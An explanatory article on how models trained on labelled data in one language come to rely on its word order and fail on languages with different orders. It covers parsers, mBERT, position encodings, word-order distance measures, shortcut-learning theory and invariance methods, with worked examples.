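# Source-Language Word Order as a Shortcut in Cross-Lingual Transfer

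## How a model trained on one language comes to depend on its word order

Cross-lingual transfer means training a language-processing model on labelled text in one language, the source language, and then using it on text in another, the target language. It is useful because annotators have labelled large amounts of English text for grammar, names and the meaning of commands, but little or none in most other languages. The source and target languages may differ in word order as well as in vocabulary, script and other grammar. English places most adjectives before the noun and most objects after the verb. In French the adjective more often follows the noun, and in Hindi and Japanese the object comes before the verb. A model trained on labels only in English can come to rely on English word order and then fail on languages with a different order.

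The English phrase *the following question* is *la question suivante* in French, literally "the question following". *Zero-resource Dependency Parsing* (Aufrant, Wisniewski and Yvon, 2016) uses this pair to explain the mistakes of a dependency parser, a program that links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. In both phrases, the noun is the head of the other two words. The parser received only word classes, not the words themselves, so its input was determiner, adjective, noun in English and determiner, noun, adjective in French. A rule such as "adjectives depend on nouns" would correctly link the adjective to the noun in both phrases.

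The parser had learned only how to handle the English word order. It worked from left to right, keeping unfinished words on a stack and upcoming words in a buffer, and a classifier chose each step based mainly on the top of the stack and the front of the buffer. In the English training sentences, the adjective was on the stack and the noun was next in the buffer. In the French phrase, these positions were reversed, so what the classifier had learned from English did not carry over. The correct step was also different, because the link from the noun to the adjective ran rightward instead of leftward.

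This parser attached 91.1% of noun-modifying adjectives correctly on English text, but only 50.8% on French. French allows adjectives on either side of the noun, with 28% of these before it and 72% after, so Aufrant and colleagues could score the two positions separately. The parser correctly attached 96.8% of the adjectives before the noun, as in English, and 34.5% of those after it. Both scores are for the same parser, language and word classes, and only the adjective's position differs between them.

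The parser fails on possessives in another way. In both *the neighbor's car* and *la voiture du voisin*, two nouns are left next to each other once the parser has dealt with the function words. It learns from English that the first noun depends on the second, but in French the second depends on the first. Two adjacent nouns are familiar to the classifier, so it applies the English analysis to the French phrase with high confidence.

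A parser trained on English can make a similar mistake in Hindi, where "Ram eats an apple" has the word order "Ram apple eats". In English, the noun just before a verb is usually its subject, so a parser that relies on position will tend to label "apple" as the subject. Word order can also mislead a part-of-speech tagger. In the French phrase *la question suivante* ("the following question"), the noun comes directly after the determiner, where English often has an adjective, so the tagger may label *question* as an adjective.

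### Zero-shot transfer, its tasks and its scores

In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, the model has seen no labelled task data in the target language. This can only work if the model receives both languages in a common form. Word classes are the crudest such form. Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a richer one in *Near or Far, Wide Range Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing*. They took ready-made word vectors (lists of 300 numbers that represent a word's typical contexts) for each language and projected them into a single space, where words with similar meanings should be close together regardless of language. They then joined each word's class to its vector.

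The team then trained the parser on English labels alone. They kept the word vectors frozen, because adjusting them to English might have disturbed their alignment with the other languages. They also used English development data to choose which version of the model to keep. They then tested the parser unchanged on thirty languages, feeding in each language's word vectors in turn.

Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Transformer encoder from 2018 pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, made separate alignment unnecessary. Researchers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole model on labelled source-language data. Transfer from English to French or Hindi is easier for mBERT than for Aufrant's parser because mBERT has already been trained on plenty of unlabelled text in those languages. However, the labelled sentences used for fine-tuning still all have English word order.

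The main alternative to transferring the model is to translate the labelled sentences into the target language and carry the labels across by aligning words. According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025), zero-shot transfer works best with high-capacity multilingual models such as XLM-R large, and translating the data is still worthwhile for models that transfer less well.

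Most of the research on word order uses one of five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The class of every word: noun, verb, adjective and so on | Accuracy |
| Named entity recognition | The stretches of text that name people, places or organisations, with their type | F1 |
| Slot filling | The parts of a command that fill known fields, such as the time in "wake me at six" | F1 |
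| Dependency parsing | The head of every word, and the relation between them, such as subject or object | UAS and LAS |
| Natural language inference | A verdict on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the stretches of text the model marked are correct) and recall (how many of the correct stretches it marked). A marked stretch counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. F1 suits tasks in which most words belong to no name or slot. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the correct head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the correct relation, so it can never be higher than UAS.

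Scores usually drop a long way from the source language to the target language. Liu, Winata and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Word Order Information in Cross-lingual Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned mBERT on English for three sequence labeling tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, it scored 97.2% on English and averaged 75.1% over thirty other languages. In named entity recognition, its F1 was 92.0 on English and averaged 73.7 over Spanish, Dutch and German. In slot filling, it scored 96.0 on English, 69.4 on Spanish and 10.5 on Thai.

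Word order does not explain all of such a drop. On the same Thai test, an older recurrent model with aligned word vectors scored 20.6, about twice mBERT's score. Thai word order was equally foreign to both models, so much of mBERT's poor result must have another cause, most likely how it represents Thai words. Aufrant's parser is cleaner evidence because it used no vocabulary, so poor translation between word vectors cannot explain its errors.

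### How order reaches the model

A recurrent neural network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. Its computations therefore depend on word order. The most common type, the LSTM, usually runs in both directions, so each word's representation reflects the words before and after it.

The Transformer, the architecture behind mBERT and today's large language models, compares all words with one another at once through an operation known as attention. Without extra help it has no access to order, as Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, show in a few lines of algebra. Let X be a matrix with one row per word, let d be the length of each row, and let Q, K and V be matrices of learned weights. The layer first scores every word against every other:

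A = XQ(XK)ᵀ / √d

It turns each row of A into weights that sum to one (the softmax function) and uses them to mix the words' contents:

M = softmax(A) XV

Shuffling the words in a sentence multiplies X by a permutation matrix P. The scores become PAPᵀ, and the output becomes P softmax(A) PᵀP XV, which equals PM because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The rest of the layer processes each row separately, so each word keeps the same vector in its new position, and "the cat chases the dog" is indistinguishable from "the dog chases the cat".

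A position encoding gives the model the information about word order that it otherwise lacks. In the absolute version, the model adds a vector for each word's place in the sentence (first, second, third) to the word's own vector. When attention multiplies these sums, the score for a pair of words splits into terms for word against word, word against position, and position against position. The position-against-position term can favour, say, the position immediately to the right, whichever word is there, which gives the model an easy way to learn an English word-order pattern.

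A relative encoding represents how far apart two words are. Dufter and colleagues compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". The extra word shifts the absolute position of every word after it, but the distance from *cat* to *dog* stays the same. Relative encodings normally keep the sign of the distance, which distinguishes the next word from the previous one. Ahmad and colleagues removed the sign, so their encoder received the distance between two words but not their order.

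*Cross-lingual Transfer with Word Order Differences*, a blog post, follows some other writing on transfer in calling Transformers "order-free" and recurrent networks "order-sensitive". "Order-free" is imprecise, because nearly every Transformer in practical use receives some position information. Generative models also get position information from blocking attention to later words, which gives the last word of a sentence more to draw on than the first, so the shuffling argument above does not hold for them. "Order-reduced" is a safer term for a model that encodes less than the full word order.

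### Regularities, shortcuts and invariance

A surface regularity is a pattern in the form of the input that helps prediction in the training data. English word order has many. Universal Dependencies is a project that annotates sentences in many languages with one scheme for grammatical relations and groups them into collections called treebanks. According to its *Treebank Statistics*, 97% of the 12,236 adjectival modifiers in one English treebank come before the word they modify, and 96% of the 12,282 objects follow the verb.

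Ahmad and colleagues found that when two adjacent English words are linked, the modifier comes first in about 80% of cases. The average across their languages is roughly 68%. Their English-trained parsers were noticeably bad at adjacent pairs in which the head comes first.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails when a regularity it depends on changes. Such a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. Aufrant and colleagues describe a shortcut without using the word. They wanted their parser to learn that adjectives depend on nouns, but it instead learned that an adjective followed by a noun depends on that noun.

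Word order is an unusual shortcut because the narrower rule is correct English grammar and would not be a flaw in a parser meant only for English. It becomes a shortcut when the parser is applied to a language that orders the same relation differently. The failure can be severe between languages with rigid, opposite orders. Bulgarian adjectives almost always precede the noun, while Hebrew adjectives follow it. A parser trained on Bulgarian attached 28.7% of Hebrew adjectives correctly, and one trained on Hebrew attached 2.8% of Bulgarian adjectives correctly. Parsers trained and tested within one language scored 97.4% on Bulgarian adjectives and 88.4% on Hebrew ones, so bad data cannot be the main cause.

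The obvious remedy is a model that relies less on word order. A model is invariant to word order if reordering the words does not change its prediction. For a task with one answer per sentence, such as natural language inference, the answer stays the same for every arrangement. For tagging and parsing, each word keeps its own label or head as it moves. A plain Transformer, without position encodings, is completely invariant in this sense.

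In most of the interesting cases, an encoder is only partly insensitive to word order. The encoder of Ahmad and colleagues, for example, uses unsigned distances between words. Reversing a whole sentence leaves these distances unchanged, so each word gets the same vector as before. The encoder is only somewhat tolerant of the French arrangement, which reorders *the following question* as *the question following*. The adjective and noun are still neighbours, but the determiner is now one step from the noun instead of two. Whether such tolerance helps depends on how much the task needs word order in the target language, since order is sometimes the only thing that distinguishes the subject from the object.

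### What "overfitting" means here

Liu and colleagues write of models that "overfit into the word order of the source language", and Ahmad and colleagues use the same verb for recurrent networks. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model has memorised quirks of its training sample, so it does worse on new examples from the same source than on the sample itself. The models in this research do not overfit in that sense, since a tagger that scores 97.2% on English sentences it has never seen has generalised very well to English.

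The model has fitted a regular property of English, not a quirk of the training sample. More English data will therefore not fix the problem, because every additional sentence has English order and strengthens the same rule. English development data will not reveal the problem either, and may even reward it, since a model that exploits English order more fully is likely to score better on English and so to be the version that researchers keep.

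Traces of the problem appear within English. Aufrant's English parser, tested on English, correctly attached 93.2% of adjectives that came before their noun and 55.0% of those that came after it. Adjectives after the noun made up only about 7% of the total in that data, so they had little effect on the overall accuracy of 91.1%. In French, a large majority of adjectives follow their noun.

### Word-order distance

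To compare many target languages, researchers need to measure how differently two languages order the same grammatical relations. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this from Universal Dependencies, using 31 languages with more than 100,000 annotated words each. They classified each grammatical link by the parts of speech of its modifier and head and by the relation between them. This separates pronoun objects from noun objects, which matters for a language like French, where an object pronoun can come before the verb, as in *je le vois* ("I see him").

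They kept the 52 most common types. For each language, they computed the share of cases of each type in which the modifier comes before its head, which gives a list of 52 numbers between 0 and 1. The distance between two languages is the Manhattan distance between their lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences across the 52 types.

A small version for English and Hindi needs only three relations, which are objects, adjectival modifiers and obliques (phrases such as "in the garden" attached to a verb). The figures come from two treebanks that contain the same sentences in translation, and they use broader relations than the 52 types. In the Universal Dependencies data for English, 98% of objects and 82% of obliques follow their head, while 99% of adjectival modifiers precede it. In Hindi, 99% of objects and 99% of obliques precede their head. The Hindi value for adjectives is an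 assumption based on the language's usual order.

| Relation | English, share before head | Hindi, share before head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Oblique | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Adjectival modifier | 0.99 | 0.99 (assumed) | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 1.78 |
| Average | | | 0.59 |

Ahmad and colleagues do not state whether they divide the sum by the number of types, but the published distances are almost certainly averages. Liu and colleagues, who follow the same method, list distances from English of 0.06 for Norwegian, 0.09 for French, 0.14 for German, 0.40 for Hindi and 0.49 for Japanese. In the example, objects alone contribute 0.97 between English and Hindi, more than double the published total of 0.40. An average over the 52 types fits these numbers. A distance of 0.40 would then mean that the share of modifier-first cases differs by 40 percentage points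 on average across types. The three-relation average is higher because it includes two of the relations on which English and Hindi differ most.

When Ahmad and colleagues grouped the languages by these lists alone, they nearly recovered the known language families. German and Dutch were outliers because they put the verb second. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), a study of how far apart languages place linked words, uses a cruder overall figure, the proportion of all links in which the head follows its dependent. Two languages could both score 50% on it while ordering every relation in opposite ways.

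The 52-type distance has its own limitations. As described, it gives every type the same weight, although the link between a preposition and its noun makes up 7.5% of all links on average and some other types make up less than 0.3%. Three of the types link a word to the artificial root of the sentence, and four link the members of a coordination such as "cats and dogs". The annotation scheme fixes the direction of these links in every language, so they add nothing to any distance and lower all the averages. The distance also doesn't measure the order of words on the same side of their head, so it can't distinguish a language with subject-object-verb order from one with object-subject-verb order.

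Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other, even though the distance between the two languages is the same. Aufrant's parser attached 50.8% of adjectives correctly when transferred from English to French, and 80.5% from French to English. French text has enough adjectives before their nouns for a parser to learn the English order, but English text has few adjectives after their nouns.

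## When theory says that ignoring word order should help

A small example shows when ignoring word order helps a model and when it hurts. The model is given two adjacent words, one of which depends on the other, and must predict which is the head. It can use two cues, word order and meaning. In the source language, the second word is the head in 95% of pairs, much as an English noun nearly always follows its adjective. Meaning identifies the true head in 80% of pairs.

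The example uses invented numbers. It assumes that meaning is equally reliable in every language and that the cues fail independently, so a pair in an unusual order is no more likely than any other to have a misleading meaning. It also assumes that without any cue, either word is equally likely to be the head.

### The two-cue calculation

The best way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for order and ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for meaning. When both cues favour the same word, the weights add up to 4.33, which gives that word a 98.7% chance of being correct. When they conflict, the word favoured by order still has an 82.6% chance of being correct, because order has the larger weight. The optimal source model therefore follows order in every pair, uses meaning only to adjust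 its confidence, and scores 95% in the source language.

Suppose the second word is the head in a fraction r of word pairs in the target language. The source model still picks the second word every time, so its accuracy is r. An order-blind model can use only meaning, so it scores 80% whatever r is. Ignoring order therefore raises accuracy when r is below 80% and lowers it when r is above 80%.

| Share of target pairs with the head second | Source model | Order-blind model | Model that has learned the target's convention |
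|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 95% |

The source model is also badly overconfident in the fully reversed language (last row). Both cues favour the same word in 23% of pairs, and in those pairs the model's confidence is 98.7% but its accuracy is only 17%.

Real models have more cues than this and rarely fail so completely. Suppose there are three cues besides order, each right 80% of the time. Their combined weight is 4.16, enough to override order when all three point the other way. In the reversed language, the source model then scores 54% instead of 5%, while a model that ignores order and follows the majority of the three cues scores 90%. Aufrant's English-trained parser was also far from failing completely on French adjectives that follow their noun.

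The break-even point is the accuracy a model could reach without word order, so it differs between grammatical relations. When an adjective stands next to a noun, word class alone is nearly enough to identify the head, so a model loses little by ignoring order. With two nouns, as in *the neighbor's car*, word class doesn't show which is the head. If the remaining cues are right only 55% of the time, a model does better by following order whenever order is right more than 55% of the time.

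Within one language pair, word order is also more reliable for some relations than for others. An English-trained model that ignored word order altogether would do better on Hindi objects, which come before the verb, but might do worse on Hindi adjectives, which come before the noun as in English.

The source model's average accuracy over a set of target languages is the average of r. Suppose nine out of ten languages follow the source's convention 95% of the time and the tenth follows it only 5% of the time. The source model then averages 86% and beats the order-blind model, even though it scores 5% in the tenth language. The order-blind model has the higher worst-case accuracy. Which model looks better therefore depends on the mix of languages in the test and on whether researchers report the average or the minimum.

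### Invariance and adaptation

The order-blind model is invariant to word order, whereas an adapted model keeps the cue and relearns how to read it in the target language. In the example, ignoring order lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points both when the target shares the source's convention and when it reverses it. Order is as informative at 5% as at 95%, because a model that has learned the reversed convention can pick the first word and be right 95% of the time. Ignoring order avoids a loss of accuracy only between 20% and 80%, where order is a weaker guide than meaning in either direction.

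Adaptation does not always need labels in the target language. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that a model can relearn an unstable cue by using a stable cue's predictions as provisional labels, provided the two cues are independent given the true answer. In the two-cue example, a learner could count how often order and meaning favour the same word in unlabelled target text. That share is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), or 0.2 + 0.6r. If it is 77%, r is 95%, as in the source. If it is 23%, r is 5%, so the learner can reverse its rule and score 95%.

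The independence condition could easily fail in real text. Speakers may use an unusual order mainly where the meaning is already clear. The two cues would then be wrong on different pairs more often than chance predicts, and the count would give a biased estimate of r.

Three labelled pairs would also be enough to tell a 95% language from a 5% one, because a majority of the three would mislead less than 1% of the time. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) has a more general result of this kind. In one of its examples, the number of target samples needed to match the best invariant model falls as 1/t², where t is the size of the shift, so larger shifts take fewer samples to adapt to. The invariant model's error stays 1/6 above that of the best model for the target.

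Requiring invariance across more languages can also remove more useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that each added domain can only shrink the set of features that are stable across all of them, so a model may lose information that several domains share. English and French both place noun objects after the verb, but requiring invariance across English, French and Hindi would remove that cue even for transfer from English to French.

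### Why training settles on order

The optimal source model in the example follows order because order is the better cue, so a learner needs no bias to follow it too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general situation with a toy task. A network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and did well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes moved, it did no better than chance. Shape and location both fit the training images perfectly, so the network could not have learned from those images which rule its designers wanted.

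Neural networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Either half was enough to determine the label. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained used only the digit, and larger models, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 work did find networks that use the vehicle, so the harder feature can be learned despite the strong bias.

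A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more predictive. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. It shows mathematically that availability can outweigh predictivity in a network with one non-linear hidden layer, but not in a linear one. One explanation is gradient starvation, in which the easy feature reduces the training error and leaves little error to drive learning of the harder one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) applies this explanation to image textures.

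Word order in the source language is probably both predictive and available. Position encodings make it easy to extract, while using meaning as a cue requires the model to learn about thousands of words. These experiments mostly used images, so applying their results to word order is an inference.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows mathematically how a majority pattern comes to dominate. It uses neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates the training of a very wide network as a linear process and splits the network's output into separate features. After training time t, the remaining error along a feature is proportional to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the feature's eigenvalue. Features of larger clusters of data have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

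Speed would not matter if all features ended up equal, but Lim and colleagues show that they do not. For a linear network and clusters whose centres are at right angles, the final weight of cluster k's feature has the size

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its centre vector and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is close to zero, both get a weight of 1. In word-order terms, English pairs with the modifier first would form the large cluster. More English text would not change its share.

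Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, take account of the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner picks the model p with the lowest total cost:

L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits needed to encode each label with the model instead of the true distribution. The learner tends to select a simple model when it has little data and can move to a complex one that predicts better when it has more. The team tested this on images that combined a digit, a colour and a small watermark. The dataset sizes at which trained networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

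More data can therefore remove some shortcuts, but only those that predict the training labels less well than the intended rule. In the two-cue example, order predicts the labels better than meaning does. Encoding each label takes 0.29 bits with order alone, 0.72 bits with meaning alone and 0.23 bits with both. Over 10,000 pairs, the order-only model needs about 4,400 fewer bits than the meaning-only model, and the gap grows with every further pair. If order is also the simpler rule, no amount of source data makes the meaning-only model preferable. Enough data would justify using meaning as well as order, but the model's decisions would stay the same.

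Exceptions within the source language may help a little. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no training signal, so the few that violate it can dominate. English has some adjectives that come after their nouns, but they can teach a parser something useful only if other cues predict them and the parser has enough capacity to learn those cues. Multilingual pre-training could also help, since Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes complex but robust rules easier to learn.

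### What several source languages can reveal

If ordinary training on one language cannot separate stable cues from local ones, a natural step is to compare several. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a general method for this. They divide the training data into environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. Here each language would be an environment. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once:

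minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier at 1 and add a penalty, whose strength is λ, for how much each environment's loss would improve if the classifier changed:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇ Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

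Suppose the two-cue model trains on one language where order is correct 95% of the time and another where it is correct 60% of the time. The best weight for order is 2.94 in the first language and 0.41 in the second, so no single classifier that uses order is optimal in both. The best weight for meaning is 1.39 in both, so the constraint keeps meaning and removes order.

Arjovsky and colleagues tried their method, invariant risk minimisation, on a similar problem with coloured digits. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, while its colour predicted the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A model trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

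The method has no effect with a single source language, because the constraint then only requires the classifier to be the best one for that language, which the optimal source model already is. Dividing the English data at random would not help, since both samples would have the same word order. Dividing it by genre would change little for adjectives, which precede the noun in nearly all English text. A second language helps only if it orders the relation differently. Bulgarian adjectives also precede their nouns, so adding Bulgarian to English would make adjective order look stable, whereas adding French would show that it varies between languages.

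*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) describes this one-source setting, in which a model must generalise to unseen domains without any target data for alignment or adaptation. English labels fit the rule "adjectives precede nouns in English" as well as they fit "adjectives precede nouns in every language". Telling these rules apart requires information from other languages, target text or a researcher's knowledge of how languages vary. Removing position encodings from a model builds in such knowledge by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish enforcing a known invariance, as this does, from their own aim of discovering unknown ones in data.

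Several source languages may still not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the method for data in which the label y, which is +1 or −1, generates two groups of features:

stable features ~ N(y·μ, σ²I), environmental features ~ N(y·μₑ, σₑ²I)

The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, but the environmental features do not. When the observed input is a linear function of these features, the method finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some solution that uses environmental features meets the constraint and has a lower training loss than that predictor.

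If the order of each of Ahmad and colleagues' 52 link types were a separate environmental feature, 53 source languages would be needed, more than the 31 they had. That is probably an overestimate, because word-order conventions tend to occur together. For instance, languages that put the object before the verb usually also have postpositions. Transfer studies that train only on English have too few source languages however the features are counted.

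Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result without assuming linearity. They construct a predictor that agrees with the best invariant one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty. It behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments sufficiently unlike those in training, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. They don't show that training will find such a predictor, but a model could pass every check for invariance on English and French and still interpret Hindi using a European word-order convention.

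Even when the set of invariances is correct, training loss can lead to a poor choice among the invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example of two invariant predictors where the one with lower loss in every training environment has higher loss across the full set of environments.

### Making languages look alike to the model

Another approach uses unlabelled target text. Researchers train the encoder so that its representations of source and target sentences have the same distribution, in the hope that a classifier trained on source labels will then work in both languages. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that this can fail completely. For a classifier h, they prove an upper limit on the target error ε_T:

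ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

ε_S is the source error and d is a distance between the two distributions of inputs. The functions f_S and f_T give the correct label, or its probability, for each input in the source and the target. Aligning the representations reduces only d.

A reversed word order affects only the last term. If a model's only input is which word comes second, that input has the same distribution in both languages, so d is zero. The source error is 5%. The probability that the second word is the head falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the last term is 0.90. The limit is therefore 95%, which is exactly the source model's error on the target language. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the aligned source and target have opposite labels. Every classifier's errors on the two add up to 100%, so lowering the source error raises the target error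 by the same amount.

They also prove a lower limit on the sum of the two errors when labels have different frequencies in the two domains:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Y_S and Y_T are the label distributions, and Z_S and Z_T are the representation distributions. The inequality applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the representations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label frequencies differ, better alignment makes the joint error worse.

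Whether label frequencies differ between languages depends partly on how the parser's labels are defined. If the label is the direction of the link, "second word is the head" makes up 95% of labels in the source and 5% in the reversed language. For perfectly aligned representations, the formula then gives a total error of at least 36%. The real minimum is 90%, because a classifier on identical representations must predict "second word" equally often in both languages, and one frequency cannot match both 95% and 5%. If the label is the head word, regardless of position, label frequencies need not differ and the formula's lower limit can fall to zero, even though the reversed convention is still a problem.

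This limit does not apply to the two-cue order-blind model, which ignores word order but uses information whose distribution can still differ between languages. A method that forces whole languages to look alike may therefore remove useful differences unrelated to order, such as how often a language uses determiners. In experiments on digit recognition, Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy rose in the first few iterations of alignment and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

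### "Dog bites man"

All these methods treat the unstable cue as something to remove. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state that aim for individual examples. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

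For word order, Z could be the convention of a language, and X(z) and X(z′) the same sentence arranged by two conventions.

This definition applies even with a single environment, but to learn such a predictor from ordinary data, researchers need Z to vary and must be able to measure it. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty that makes predictions statistically independent of Z, either overall or among examples with the same label. The right version depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In one of their tests on product reviews, the wrong version made the model more sensitive to Z. Parsing could fit either case, because a speaker's intended structure produces the sentence, while an annotator's label comes from reading it. The convention barely varies in English-only data, so there is little for either penalty to measure, but researchers can create the missing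 word orders by rearranging sentences.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training data is also the best such predictor in the target. A predictor that isn't counterfactually invariant may still do better there, because the invariant one discards every part of the input that Z influences, even a part that is useful in every domain. This loss is harmless only if the association is purely spurious, meaning that the discarded part adds no information about the label once Z and the rest of the input are known.

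Word order does not meet that condition. In English, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who bites whom. A model that ignores order must give both the same reading. It would probably choose the more plausible one, with the dog biting, and get the second sentence wrong. Geirhos and colleagues warn of such "excessive invariance", and a model that guesses from the words alone is using a shortcut too.

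A language could have the same words as English but put the object first and the subject last. In that language, "dog bites man" would mean that the man bites the dog. Because the same string has opposite meanings, no rule that uses only word order can be right in both languages. Word order still identifies the subject in each language once the convention is known, but the English rule that the noun before the verb is the subject doesn't transfer.

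The term "spurious" is therefore misleading here, because the link between grammatical role and position is real in both languages, although it runs in opposite directions. To say that the dog did the biting, an English speaker puts *dog* first, so the role determines the position. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the term for a similar reason. They argue that if the label causes a feature, the resulting correlation is not spurious, even when it varies between environments.

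A better model would first work out which convention applies and then use order accordingly. Marty and colleagues write down this kind of predictor, which averages over the environments e that an input x might have come from:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x)

They present it as a risk because it can fail in an environment absent from training. For languages with labelled data, a parser should do exactly this, and it is easy because a few words are usually enough to tell English from Hindi. For a new language, the model would have to infer the word-order convention from unlabelled text or from what it learned in pre-training. A model fine-tuned only on English labels has seen one way of interpreting word order for the task, and it will use that one in every language unless pre-training supplied another.

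## Comparisons of transfer between real languages

If relying on the source language's word order hurts transfer, a model should do worse on languages that order words differently. Researchers can check this by training a separate copy of the same model on each of many languages, testing each copy on the other languages, and comparing the scores with the differences in word order.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, compared transfer between real languages for part-of-speech tagging with mBERT, using Universal Dependencies data. They grouped the languages by their usual order of subject, verb and object, and averaged the accuracy over all pairs of different languages.

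| Source languages | Accuracy on subject-verb-object targets | Accuracy on subject-object-verb targets |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | 81.55% | 66.52% |
| Subject-object-verb | 63.98% | 64.22% |

The first row fits a simple word-order account, since accuracy drops by 15 points when the target language puts the verb last. Some individual language pairs fit it too. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT tagged 87.1% of Bulgarian words correctly but only 49.4% of Japanese words. Both languages use a different script from English, so an unfamiliar script alone cannot explain the gap. Pires and colleagues suggested word order as a possible reason, because Bulgarian has the same basic order as English and Japanese does not.

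In the second row, the difference for models trained on subject-object-verb languages is only 0.24 points. A match in word order alone does not explain this, because these models should then do much better on other subject-object-verb languages. Nor is it enough that subject-object-verb languages are harder to tag, because the second row would then show the same 15-point drop as the first.

A combination of the two effects fits the results if subject-object-verb targets lower every model's score by 7.4 points and a match between source and target word order raises it by 7.6 points. For subject-verb-object sources, both effects favour subject-verb-object targets, by a total of 15 points. For subject-object-verb sources, the two effects nearly cancel out.

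However, the benefit of a match may come from something other than word order. Of the 24 subject-verb-object languages, 21 are European and 20 use the Latin alphabet, so two of them often share a family, a script and many words. The ten subject-object-verb languages are Basque, Persian, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. They come from six families and use seven writing systems, so two of them may have little in common besides word order. Hindi and Urdu are an exception. They are very closely related, and a model trained on Urdu tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly despite the different script.

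The results for adjectives are also lopsided. Models trained on languages that put the adjective after the noun scored 79.64% on targets with the same order and 75.10% on adjective-first targets. Models trained on adjective-first languages scored only 73.29% on adjective-first targets, even though the order matched.

### Correlations with word-order distance

Grouping languages by one or two features discards most of the differences in their word order. Ahmad and colleagues instead used their 52-type word-order distance. For parsers trained on English, they found a correlation of about 0.90 between a target language's distance from English and the loss of parsing accuracy, and a rank correlation of 0.87.

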